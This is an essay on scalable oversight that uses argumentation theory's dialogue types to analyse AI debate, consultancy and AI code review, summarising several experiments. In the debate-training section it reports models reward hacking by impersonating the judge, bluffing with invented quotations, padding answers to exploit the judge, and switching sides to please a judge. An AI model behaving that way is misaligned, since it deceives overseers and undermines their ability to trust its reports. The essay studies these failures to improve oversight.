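# Which kind of dialogue should AI-assisted verification be?

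## Six kinds of dialogue and the problem of checking a stronger AI

AI-assisted verification means checking an AI system's work with help from AI systems, sometimes including the one that did the work. Most of this help comes through conversation. A person might listen to two systems argue, question one system, or follow along while several look for an error together. Argumentation theory, a field between philosophy and linguistics that studies how people reason with one another, classifies conversations by their purpose, because a move can be fair in one kind and a fallacy in another. A threat, for example, is ordinary in wage bargaining but worthless as evidence. The field developed around human conversation, but the question of purpose also applies to any method of supervising an AI through conversation.

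Scalable oversight refers to methods by which a person or weaker model can supervise an AI that is more capable at the task. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, expected any solution to involve getting trustworthy information out of untrustworthy models. This leaves the judge, the person or weaker model that must accept or reject an AI's answer, with a capable assistant but no straightforward way to be certain that any decision made with its help is right.

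Asking the assistant to explain itself does not solve the judge's problem. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider a user who receives an argument they could not have produced, and point out that a model's explanation need not describe how the model reached its answer. They also cite a 2024 fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, in which a language model's explanations made people more efficient but led them to accept convincing but wrong answers. The problem may get worse with scale. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) raises the possibility that, past some level of difficulty, a human judge cannot tell the truth from a sophisticated lie.

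### A software change that needs a reviewer

Programmers already face a mild form of this problem. When a colleague or an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own) proposes a change to a program, a reviewer reads it and accepts it, rejects it or sends it back for more work. AI can now write changes faster than people can review them, as Newman, Bird and colleagues describe in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of 2,590 developers at one large software company. When asked whether their reviewing had moved towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, 71% of those who answered agreed and 14% disagreed. Developers who used AI to review did not report less trouble keeping up than those who didn't.

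The AI that helps check a piece of work may be closely related to the AI that produced it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated reviewer at OpenAI that shares its underlying model with the agent that writes the code. The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by the agent, and 46% of those comments led to a change in the code. Although the reviewer helps, Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, since teams could start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee.

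Suppose an online shop's AI agent has written a change to the payment system. The change adds a log of failed payments that staff at an outside support firm can read. The agent says the change does not expose customer data. A reviewer who knows the payment system only roughly has one afternoon to decide whether to approve it.

This reviewer could use AI help in several ways. In AI debate, two AIs defend opposing answers, here "it exposes data" and "it does not", and a judge decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In consultancy, one AI argues for an answer and responds to the judge's questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline to compare with debate, and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

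Zhang and colleagues observe that an everyday review, in which a person questions the one model whose answer is being checked, has the structure of consultancy. Outside an experiment, though, nobody knows how often the model is wrong. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution* proposes a different kind of dialogue, in which the models work through their disagreement together and the judge checks the consensus they reach. Because debaters try to win, while models resolving a disagreement are supposed to share a goal, one standard of good conduct is unlikely to suit both.

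### The typology of Walton and Krabbe

In 1995 the philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe published *Commitment in Dialogue*, a book that includes a classification of the main types of dialogue. Each type has a starting situation, a goal that the participants share and an aim that each of them pursues individually. The shared goal is what the dialogue as a whole is for, and it can differ sharply from what anyone in it wants. Two people who haggle over a used car each want the better price, while the point of the haggling is to reach a deal. Walton and Macagno reprint the 1995 table in *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity* (2007). In slightly plainer words, it runs:

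| Type | Starting situation | Shared goal | Participants' aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflicting points of view | Resolve the conflict by talking | Persuade the other party |
| Inquiry | Nobody knows the answer | More knowledge, and agreement on it | Find a proof, or destroy one |
| Information-seeking | One party lacks knowledge | Spread knowledge and reveal positions | Gain, pass on, show or hide what one knows |
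| Deliberation | Something has to happen | Reach a decision | Influence the outcome |
| Negotiation | Conflicting interests, and a need to cooperate | Make a deal | Get the most for oneself |
| Eristic (quarrelling) | Conflict and antagonism | A provisional settlement of the relationship | Strike at the other party and win in the eyes of onlookers |

The aims listed under information-seeking include hiding what one knows. Walton's later version of the table, in *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*, has the participants only acquire or give information. The older wording is more useful for supervising an AI because it covers the case where the AI hides what it knows.

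Walton's later table also includes a seventh type, discovery dialogue, which McBurney and Parsons identified in 2001 in *Chance Discovery Using Dialectical Argumentation*. Participants in an inquiry know from the start which statement they want to prove or disprove, whereas in a discovery dialogue the question may emerge only as they talk. The reviewer and the agent would be having a discovery dialogue if they asked what could go wrong with the payment change before anyone had thought of customer data.

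Walton calls the types normative models, meaning standards for judging a conversation, and a real conversation may match none of them exactly. He reports that Lamiani and colleagues (2017) compared 30 hemophilia consultations with a formal model of deliberation and found at least one deliberation in 80% of them. In some of those consultations, the opening or closing stage was missing. This was not counted against the model but taken as a sign that doctor and patient had started to argue about a treatment without settling what they had to decide, or had stopped before deciding it.

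Ordinary talk also mixes the types. A committee meeting can contain all six, according to Walton and Macagno. An everyday debate combines persuasion with some quarrel, and its speakers aim to win over a third party. Conversations also change type midway, which theorists call a dialectical shift, and the change can help or do harm. Computer scientists still build on the typology. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), for instance, uses it to classify the exchanges in which it tests language models.

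### One question, four purposes

Negotiation and quarrelling would do little to help the reviewer of the payment change. A deal about whether the log is safe would not change the log. The other four types are all plausible, and each can begin with the reviewer asking, "Can customer data get into the log?"

In a persuasion dialogue, the reviewer has already said the change looks unsafe, so the question is a challenge. The agent replies, "No, it records only order numbers, and you agreed earlier that an order number identifies nobody." The reply builds on something the reviewer has already accepted, which is how persuasion is meant to work.

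The reviewer may also ask the question because they don't know the answer and think the agent does, which makes the dialogue information-seeking. For example, the reviewer asks, "Can customer data get into the log?" and the agent replies, "No, it records only order numbers; the settings file lists the fields." The reviewer now has an answer, which may be wrong, and a place to check it.

In an inquiry, neither party knows the answer yet. The agent answers the same question with "No, it records only order numbers on the two routes I have traced, but I have not looked at refunds." This "no" contributes to a proof, and the inquiry is not finished until somebody has looked at refunds.

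In deliberation, the exchange is about what to do. "Can customer data get into the log?" "No, it records only order numbers, so we could release the change today and give the support firm access next week." The fact about order numbers is a reason for a plan, and the natural next move is to compare that plan with another.

Someone who read only the question and the first half of each answer could not tell the four dialogues apart. This matters most when the participants have different beliefs about which kind of dialogue they are in. A reviewer who thinks it is an inquiry may treat a statement as a finding when the agent, trying to persuade, chose it as the most convincing thing it could say.

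### Commitment

To judge any of these exchanges, a reviewer needs to know which statements the agent has committed itself to. Argumentation theorists use the term commitment, which goes back to the philosopher Charles Hamblin's *Fallacies* (1970). *Editors' Introduction* (Walton and Johnson, 2011) defines a commitment as a proposition that an agent has gone on record as accepting. Asserting a statement adds it to the participant's set of commitments, and retracting it removes it. In Hamblin's approach, a speaker can be committed to a statement without believing it, whereas the more usual model of a rational agent starts from private beliefs and desires.

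A stock example is the question "Have you stopped cheating on your income tax returns?" Logic textbooks treat it as a trick because either answer admits to cheating. *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* (Walton, 1993) argues that the question is reasonable if the respondent has already admitted to cheating in the same cross-examination. Judging the question therefore requires checking the record of the dialogue, not what either party believes.

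This is convenient for supervising AI, because a reviewer can hold a model to what it has said without establishing what it believes, or whether it believes anything. If the agent says that the log contains only order numbers, and later says that support staff can use the log to phone the customer back, the reviewer can point to both statements and ask for an explanation. However, a contradiction proves that at least one statement is false without showing which, and an agent that tells the same falsehood consistently never contradicts itself.

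Walton separates a speaker's explicit commitments from a "dark side" of commitments that others can only infer from the speaker's position and conduct. His remedy is to ask the speaker directly. For example, when the agent says that the payment change does not expose customer data, it probably commits itself to the view that order numbers are not customer data. The agent has never stated that view, and the reviewer may disagree with it.

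How firmly a commitment binds depends on the type of dialogue. In persuasion, participants can generally retract a statement they have accepted, and they should do so at once if it turns out to be demonstrably false. An inquiry in its strict form is cumulative, meaning that participants cannot retract what they have accepted, so they should accept only what they can firmly establish. In a negotiation, a commitment is instead a concession of goods or services that the speaker hopes the other side will match.

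### Burden of proof

The burden of proof determines who must support a claim, and to what standard, before the others have to accept it. Walton distinguishes a global burden, which governs the whole dialogue, from local burdens, which apply to single moves and can shift between participants. He defines the global burden as a set {P, T, S}, where P is the participants, T is the statement that one of them has to prove or cast into doubt, and S is the standard of proof. In law, for example, most civil cases require only that a statement be more likely true than not, while criminal cases require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

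Who carries the burden of proof can decide the outcome by itself. Suppose the agent states that the change does not expose customer data. If the agent has to prove this and hasn't by the end of the afternoon, the change goes back. If the reviewer has to show a leak instead and hasn't found one, the change goes live on the same evidence.

Participants set the burden of proof at the opening of both a persuasion dialogue and an inquiry. In a persuasion dialogue they can place it on one side or both, but in an inquiry it cannot fall on one side, because everyone gathers evidence for and against the same statement. The standard of proof is also higher in an inquiry, since the purpose is to settle the matter so that it never has to be reopened. An inquiry can also conclude that the evidence is insufficient either way, which is a verdict a reviewer may badly need.

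A deliberation opens without a burden of proof because nobody has proposed anything yet. Anyone who then makes a proposal can expect to be asked to justify it. Answering that request starts a persuasion dialogue inside the deliberation, and the proposer takes on the burden of proof that applies in persuasion. The participants choose the best proposal, even if it is only marginally better than the next. They could therefore choose "release it today" over "release it next week" while the question about the log is still open.

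Of the six kinds of dialogue, information-seeking involves burdens of proof the least. According to Walton, they arise when the questioner has to argue for access to the information, or when its reliability is a concern. Reliability is usually a concern when a judge questions an AI that the judge has no grounds to trust, unlike when a tourist questions a shopkeeper. An information-seeking dialogue used for oversight therefore needs a standard of proof that ordinary information-seeking lacks.

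Walton also discusses an objection to local burdens by Hahn and Oaksford (2007). They accepted a burden for the main thesis but doubted that every claim needs one, since a speaker who ignores a challenge runs only a small risk of failing to persuade. Walton answers that a third party may be listening. An audience notices when a speaker cannot defend a claim and holds that against the speaker's side. This fits AI debate, where the judge is the third party. In consultancy, the judge is also the only one who can challenge a claim, and has to know enough to recognize which claims need challenging.

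Concluding from a review without comments that "there is no leak" because "nobody found a leak" is an argument from ignorance. Walton and Macagno consider such arguments reasonable in an inquiry and fallacious in most deliberations, and the difference presumably depends on how thoroughly somebody has searched. OpenAI's reviewer is less thorough than it could be, because Trębacz and colleagues sensibly chose to let it miss somewhat more real bugs in return for fewer false alarms, since programmers stop using a noisy tool. This makes its comments more credible, but it also makes a review without comments weaker evidence that the code has no bugs.

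### What makes a type suitable for verification

The right type of dialogue depends partly on what each party believes. *What Kind of Argument Are We Going to Have Today?* (Cogan, Parsons and McBurney, 2005) sets out the conditions for three of the types. Persuasion fits when two parties hold opposite beliefs about a statement, information-seeking when one has a view and the other has none, and inquiry when neither has a view. The paper then points out that participants can't use this scheme to choose a dialogue, because they don't know what the other party believes and can only have beliefs about it. The reviewer of the payment change is in this position, not knowing whether the agent traced every route into the log or guessed.

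Cogan and colleagues also noticed gaps in the typology, which Walton and Krabbe never claimed was complete, and filled one with what they call a verification dialogue. One party, who may already hold an opinion, asks whether the other thinks a statement is true, and the dialogue succeeds if the other asserts it. The name is misleading here, because such a dialogue would tell the reviewer only what the agent is prepared to assert, which the reviewer already knows.

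Conflicts of interest matter separately from knowledge. Walton notes that each participant in a persuasion dialogue presents only the information that helps their own side, which this type of dialogue allows. Deliberation requires participants to share their information and preferences, so a participant who holds back damages it. Whether an AI's interests conflict with the judge's depends partly on its training. Michael and colleagues point out that if people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training a model on their ratings will teach it to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

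Persuasion can also succeed when the conclusion is false. Walton defines rational persuasion by four conditions: the listener does not yet accept the conclusion, the speaker presents an argument for it, the listener accepts all the premises, and the argument is valid by the criteria the two adopted at the opening. No condition requires the premises to be true. Suppose the reviewer did agree that an order number identifies nobody, but the support firm can look up a name and address from any order number. The agent has then persuaded the reviewer rationally, and customer data is exposed. A judge needs a correct verdict, but that is not the shared goal of persuasion or of deliberation, which aims at a decision. Inquiry comes closest, provided its participants cooperate.

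That condition raises the question of what happens if someone lies, which formal models of dialogue often leave out. The agents that Cogan and colleagues describe may assert only what they can support with an acceptable argument from their own beliefs, so they cannot deliberately lie. Zhang and colleagues instead limit the chance of accepting a false claim whatever strategy the model uses, but their method needs checks with a known chance of exposing the falsehood. For the payment change, a check could be as simple as reading some log entries at random. If the agent says the log stores "only order numbers" when it also stores addresses, an information-seeking dialogue can end in error unless someone opens the log, which the opposing AI in a debate has a reason to do.

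## Persuasion: AI debate before a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out AI debate as a game:

1. Both AIs see a question.
2. Each of them states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which AI won.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one AI's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to make its own victory as likely as possible.

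Irving and colleagues suggest instructing the judge to pick the AI that said the most useful true thing. They call the debaters Alice and Bob. For the payment change, Alice might answer that it does not expose customer data, and Bob that it does. Bob points out that anyone with access to the customer database can turn an order number into a name and address. Alice replies that the support firm has no such access, and Bob quotes the line in the settings file that grants it. The reviewer, who had never heard of this setting, can now settle the matter by reading that line.

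Debate was originally proposed as a way of training AI. A model debates a copy of itself many times and learns to argue in whatever way wins. Once trained, it can answer questions without debating. Most later experiments have skipped the training and measured whether reading a debate helps a judge. The reviewer would also use debate as an aid to judging.

A debate can be short because it covers very little of the subject. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A full comparison would include the beaches, the weather in February and every other destination. The debaters leave all this out because each makes the attack that seems most likely to succeed, so the judge sees one line of argument from a very large tree. If Alice now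 switches to Hawaii, she loses, because switching concedes that Bali beat Alaska. Ordinary persuasion, by contrast, generally lets participants retract what they have said.

### Why lying should be harder than refuting a lie

The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, the best strategy for both AIs would be to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may be true in some settings and false in others.

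"AI Safety via Debate" describes an informal test in which people argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal a single pixel to the judge. If Alice truthfully says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, Bob has to explain the green some other way, perhaps as a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also be green just above or below the spot, and Bob has to invent another explanation. Eventually they disagree about one pixel, and Alice reveals it. Once the players knew the game, lying was extremely difficult. However, this works only because nobody can fake the pixel. Two AIs could argue forever about a coin toss if nobody ever uncovered the coin. In the payment example, the settings file serves the same purpose as the pixel.

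Irving and colleagues also ran an experiment without language. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Two programs saw the whole digit and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% with six pixels from a debate. In those debates, the liar had to name its false digit in advance. When it could adapt its claim during the game, the honest program won only 74.4% of games. Much of the improvement therefore depended on the liar's commitment, which is a reason to have debaters state their answers before they argue.

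A human judge has a harder task than this classifier. People tend to evaluate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a judge who starts with a false belief may keep it whatever Bob says. The decisive step may involve concepts the judge doesn't know. Some conclusions rest on many weak pieces of evidence, and a debate that follows one line of argument may represent them badly. The judge also has to accept the unusual rule that refuting one of the opponent's points is enough to win. If Bob makes a moving argument and a misleading one, and Alice exposes only the misleading one, the judge may still believe the moving one.

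Irving and colleagues accept a debate that ends in a justified admission of ignorance, but say that successful lies could be disastrous. In the same year, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) questioned whether the claim about lying holds for statements that nobody can easily check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

### Persuasion in front of a third party

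AI debate looks like a persuasion dialogue, partly because both are zero-sum. In *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, a review of dialogue games, Prakken (2006) observes that persuasion between two parties is zero-sum because at most one side gives up its point of view, and the side that keeps its own wins. He suggests that this may be the main feature that distinguishes persuasion from information-seeking, deliberation and inquiry.

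Pure persuasion and AI debate differ in how they end. In what Prakken calls pure persuasion, the participants' own commitments determine the outcome. The proponent of a claim wins when the opponent concedes it, and the opponent wins when the proponent retracts it, so a participant who never gives in cannot lose. He contrasts this with conflict resolution, where somebody can lose without changing position, as when a court convicts a defendant who still claims innocence. AI debate is conflict resolution in this sense, because Alice does not need to convince Bob, and Bob would lose his reward by admitting that she had.

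In AI debate, a good argument has to build on premises that the judge accepts, whereas in ordinary persuasion it builds on premises that the opponent accepts. Two capable AIs may agree on a great deal that the judge doesn't know or believe.

Walton and Krabbe's account of debate as part persuasion and part quarrel also includes this third party. Debate has more rules than a quarrel, which has almost none, but Walton and Macagno explain that how strict they are depends on the institution. A university debate, for example, forbids personal attacks that a political debate allows. The main goal of debate in their table is to accommodate the conflicting points of view. Accommodating them would be of little use to the reviewer, who wants to know whether the log leaks. Debate has to rely on its rules and judge for correct verdicts, because the debaters' own aims do not produce them.

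### What an adjudicator can do

Courts have long dealt with this problem. *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues* (Prakken, 2008) adds a neutral adjudicator to the formal model of persuasion. In its example, a plaintiff claims 500 euros under a sales contract. The defendant disputes the signature, and the judge rules that the plaintiff must prove it is genuine. The defendant then produces a court document declaring the defendant insane at the time. The plaintiff submits a laboratory report showing that this document is forged, but does so too late, and the judge excludes it. Finally, the plaintiff argues that nobody could have known about the insanity because the defendant looked normal.

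All of this belongs to the argumentation phase, in which the parties make, dispute, concede and retract claims while the adjudicator mostly manages the exchange. After each party's turn, the adjudicator can rule a statement inadmissible, assign the burden of production (the duty to offer evidence on a disputed point) or end the phase. In the decision phase, only the adjudicator speaks. The judge in the example accepts the signature but rejects the last argument, so the claim fails. The judge's reason is that the plaintiff could have looked in the court's register, which neither party had mentioned.

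The adjudicator also settles the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses on an issue if the evidence is balanced. Prakken separates both of these from a tactical burden that nobody assigns. It falls on whichever party would lose if the exchange stopped at that moment, and it moves back and forth as they argue. AI debate has the tactical burden too, and little else:

| Power | Prakken's adjudicator | Judge in AI debate |
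|---|---|---|
| Exclude a statement | Yes, after the turn that contains it | No, but can hold it against the debater in the verdict |
| Say who must offer evidence on a point | Yes | No, the debaters choose what to support |
| End the arguments | Yes | No, they stop at the limit or when a debater resigns |
| Decide who loses if the evidence is balanced | Yes, before the decision phase | Only if the judge's instructions provide for it |
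| Use a consideration that neither side raised | Yes, as a stated argument | Yes, without having to state it |
| Reject what both parties agree on | No | In some versions |

Irving and colleagues had a good reason not to let the judge end the debate. In the vacation example, a judge who stopped as soon as they felt sure would have chosen Bali before hearing about the passport. The lack of a burden of persuasion is harder to defend. Someone reviewing a change to a payment system would presumably want it to fail when the arguments are evenly matched, but if the rules are the same for both answers, the outcome depends on the judge's temperament. An instruction to the judge could easily fix this.

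Unlike a court, the judge in AI debate can sometimes reject a claim that both sides accept. Prakken's adjudicator has to close the case if the defendant concedes the plaintiff's main claim. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judge could reject the answer under review even if the critic agreed with it. That is a sensible precaution, since two copies of one model may share a mistake.

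### When debate helps a judge

The best early results came when the debaters had information the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models argued about a text that the judge could not see. Elasky and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy in that setting and that its advantage weakened when the judge could also read the text, so some of the benefit came from debaters finding the right passage. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on mathematics, programming and logic, where the gains over consultancy were smaller. Without hidden information, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

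Elasky and colleagues looked for the condition that determines whether debate succeeds or fails. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles whose answers a program could check. A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a weaker model, which saw the whole task and the proposed answer, judged whether the answer was correct. In the debate version, another instance of the stronger model also said whether it agreed and why before the judge decided. They scored judges with macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

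Debate beat consultancy on three of the five pairings of debater and judge:

| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
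| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, the judge's rate of approving wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, without the judge rejecting many more right ones. Extra computation does not seem to explain this, because on the programming problems, adding another AI that argued for an answer did not work as well as debate.

Two conditions predicted success: the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone, and the judge then checked what the critic said. Neither was true in the unsuccessful pairings. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82% of cases. With a critic, this fell to between 16 and 31%, because the judge summarized the critic's opinion instead of testing it. In Prakken's terms, it stopped contributing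 arguments of its own. The evidence covers only five pairings, and Elasky and colleagues call these conditions a hypothesis, but a team could test them on old cases before relying on a critic.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In 94 to 99% of cases, judges who read only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who read the full debate. This may be partly because the critic was free to agree and both AIs could win or lose together, so the game was no longer zero-sum. By Prakken's criterion, this format is hardly persuasion, and the critic behaves more like an independent examiner than an advocate.

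### Human and AI judges compared

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. One copy defended a true statement about a scientific or technological subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and the other defended a false one. Each had three turns of at most 100 words. The study included 507 non-experts across five experimental conditions, and the researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the participants started with a false general belief about the subject. The judges chose between the two statements before and after the debate.

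The table gives results for individual judges, except AI judges that the researchers had instructed to hold a particular belief. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a change at least as large as the one observed.

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
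| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

People improved the most but were still less accurate at the end than every other judge except Gemma, with more than two in five choosing the false statement. Among people who questioned a single AI consultant, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. This difference is the main evidence that an opponent helps human judges, though the consultancy group started ten points higher and so had fewer errors to correct.

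The fall in Claude Sonnet 4's score could be due to chance. Its score also fell when it judged consultancies, from 84.38% to 76.56%, and that fall is less likely to be chance (p = .041). The model therefore seems to have trouble reading persuasive text, with or without an opponent. The study's title is also a little too sweeping, since GPT-5.2 improved.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works better when it gives the judge missing information than when it has to overturn a belief. The AI judges probably knew most of the facts from their training, so they had little to gain. They also couldn't test the debaters' claims the way a judge of programming problems or puzzles can test a critic's counterexample, by working it through. A judge who reads two confident accounts of American aviation policy in the 1970s can check them only against memory, because neither debater can show evidence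 that the judge could verify directly.

Combining the verdicts of several human judges improved accuracy further. When the verdicts were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having the judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve it further. Panels of identical AI judges did worse in discussion than people. In panels of seven, a member who held the right answer against the majority gave it up 16.5% of the time, while a member who held the wrong answer against the majority corrected it only 8.6% of the time.

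### Arguing against one's own beliefs

In most of these experiments, "lying" means defending a statement that the researchers know to be false. An AI that sincerely believes the false statement isn't lying, and might argue for it as well as an honest opponent argues for the truth. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tried to separate falsehood from insincerity. They used 145 moral dilemmas and other questions without agreed answers, and counted a stance as a model's belief if the model kept to it when they repeated and rephrased the question. Four models then debated both sides before a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

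All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But GPT-5-chat, comparing individual arguments without being told where they came from, rated the arguments against the models' own beliefs as clearer and more relevant. If the same holds for human readers, the clarity and relevance of an argument are a poor guide to whether the model believes it.

Carro and colleagues read the first result as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Another possible explanation is that the judge already agreed with the sincere debaters. It chose the same side of a question in about 85% of repeated trials, whoever was arguing, so its own opinions clearly mattered. If models trained in similar ways also share moral opinions, a debater who argues sincerely will usually be on the judge's side. Because the questions had no correct answers, the experiment cannot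 show whether sincerity led to better verdicts.

The researchers also found that when a model could choose its side and was told that the judge held the opposite opinion, it often switched to the judge's side. Assigning the sides prevents this, but it makes one debater defend a falsehood. When debaters spoke in turn, the judge favored the second speaker in nearly every pairing of models. Debaters in the 2018 game also speak in turn, although Irving and colleagues foresaw this kind of advantage and suggested simultaneous statements as one remedy.

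### Does debate reward persuasiveness over truth?

An AI wins a debate by getting the judge's vote, whether or not it is right. If the judge has a weakness, such as a liking for long answers, training will teach the AIs to exploit it. Irving and colleagues admit that training AI to be convincing sounds much like training it to deceive. They reply that the other AI is rewarded for exposing the deception. They also considered rewarding both AIs for honesty, but nobody can define honesty well enough to reward it, and the two AIs could then collude on a consistent lie.

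Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this reply by training debaters. One model learned to play both Alice, who solves a competition-level mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticizes her solution. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor, and Bob received the rest. For comparison, the researchers trained Alice alone before the same judge. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

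Without an opponent, Alice learned to cheat by writing comments as if she were the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, she was doing this in about 90% of her solutions. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and her reward kept rising as her accuracy fell. With Bob as her opponent, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when she trained alone, and did not collapse afterwards. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. An opponent can therefore have the effect described in the reply, at least in mathematics.

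But Bob also found the judge's weaknesses. In early runs without a word limit, he won on almost every problem by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, and Kenton and colleagues believe that debaters will exploit the judge unless something restricts them. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and most of its space to write, Bob began to bluff, inventing quotations from Alice's solution and falsely saying that she had misread the question. Given a turn to respond, Alice used capital letters and accusations, and the exchange resembled Walton and Krabbe's eristic element.

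Bob's behavior shows that the reply is incomplete. He is rewarded for exposing falsehood only when Alice is wrong, and when she is right he is rewarded for making a true answer look false. Instructing him to confirm correct solutions made no difference, because the reward outweighed the instruction. Rewarding him directly for truth didn't solve the problem either. In a separate experiment, Bob learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but he made slow progress at convincing the judge of the truth when his reward depended on it.

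The incentive works in both directions only if somebody can refute false criticism as well as false answers. This may explain why rebuttals helped the weakened judge here but didn't help in Elasky and colleagues' study. Their critics weren't trained to win, and their mistakes were mostly approvals of wrong answers, so there was little false criticism to rebut. A reviewer who asks an ordinary model for one independent critique can probably do without a rebuttal, but if the AIs are trained to win debates, Alice should get a chance to respond.

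An adjudicator who could exclude statements would stop some of Bob's tricks. The word limit already works as a rough rule of admissibility, although it also keeps Bob from explaining subtle errors properly. A rule against false quotations would be more precise, and a simple program could enforce it by comparing each quotation with the transcript. The program would not catch a false claim about what the support firm's staff can see, because somebody has to check that in the settings file.

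## Information-seeking: questioning one AI as an expert

Most people who want help from an AI ask one model a question, read the answer and perhaps ask another question, rather than arrange a debate. This is information-seeking in Walton and Krabbe's typology. In *Interrogating the Black Box*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and Nieves (2021) call it the only asymmetric type.

The questioner presumes that the other party knows the answer and is willing to share it. A judge can usually assume, at least provisionally, that the model knows the answer. Nobody needs scalable oversight for a model that knows less than the judge, and a team can test a model's knowledge with questions whose answers they already have. These tests do not show that the model is willing to share what it knows, because a model that tells the truth when somebody could catch a lie may still lie when nobody could, which is when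 a judge needs help.

Aler Tubella and colleagues can assume willingness because they count a system's behavior as its answer. In their framework, an "investigator" program queries a "suspect" AI system to find out whether it obeys a policy. Their example is a film recommender whose suggestions must cover at least ten genres when the input is an independent action film with a female director. The investigator enters such films and checks the suggestions. By contrast, the agent that wrote the payment change answers in words, which may not match what the code does.

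### Six questions for an expert

A reviewer who takes the agent's word for it is relying on what argumentation theorists call an argument from expert opinion. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, gives its form, or scheme:

- Source E is an expert in subject domain S, which contains proposition A.
- E asserts that A is true.
- Therefore, A is true.

The argument is defeasible, meaning it supports its conclusion only until somebody finds a good reason for doubt. Walton lists six critical questions that help find such a reason. In the payment example, E is the agent and A is "the change does not expose customer data".

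| Walton's question | For the payment change | Can the reviewer answer it without the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise: how credible is E as an expert source? | How often have the agent's earlier changes turned out to be safe? | Yes, if the team keeps records |
| Field: is E an expert in the field that A is in? | The agent knows the code, but does it know what the support firm's staff can look up? | Partly, by checking which systems the agent had access to |
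| Opinion: what did E assert that implies A? | The agent said that the log records only order numbers. Does A follow? | Yes, by reading its words closely |
| Trustworthiness: is E personally reliable as a source? | If the agent had found a leak, would it say so? | No |
| Consistency: is A consistent with what other experts assert? | Does a colleague or an unrelated model agree? | Only with another expert's help |
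| Backup evidence: is E's assertion based on evidence? | Which file determines what the log records? | Partly: the reviewer can open the file, but may not know whether other files matter |

The opinion question requires the least expertise and would help the most here, because the reviewer can notice the unstated assumption about order numbers without understanding the code.

Walton's main example also includes a check that a layperson could make. In 1985 the Getty Museum bought a statue, supposedly ancient Greek, for seven million dollars. A geologist concluded that its surface could only have formed over many centuries, and it took a marine chemist to cast doubt on this by producing the same effect in a laboratory. But anyone with an old directory could have discovered that a letter about the statue's history, dated 1952, had a postcode that did not exist until 1972. The postcode does not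 prove that the statue is a forgery, and the museum's label says it may be either ancient or forged.

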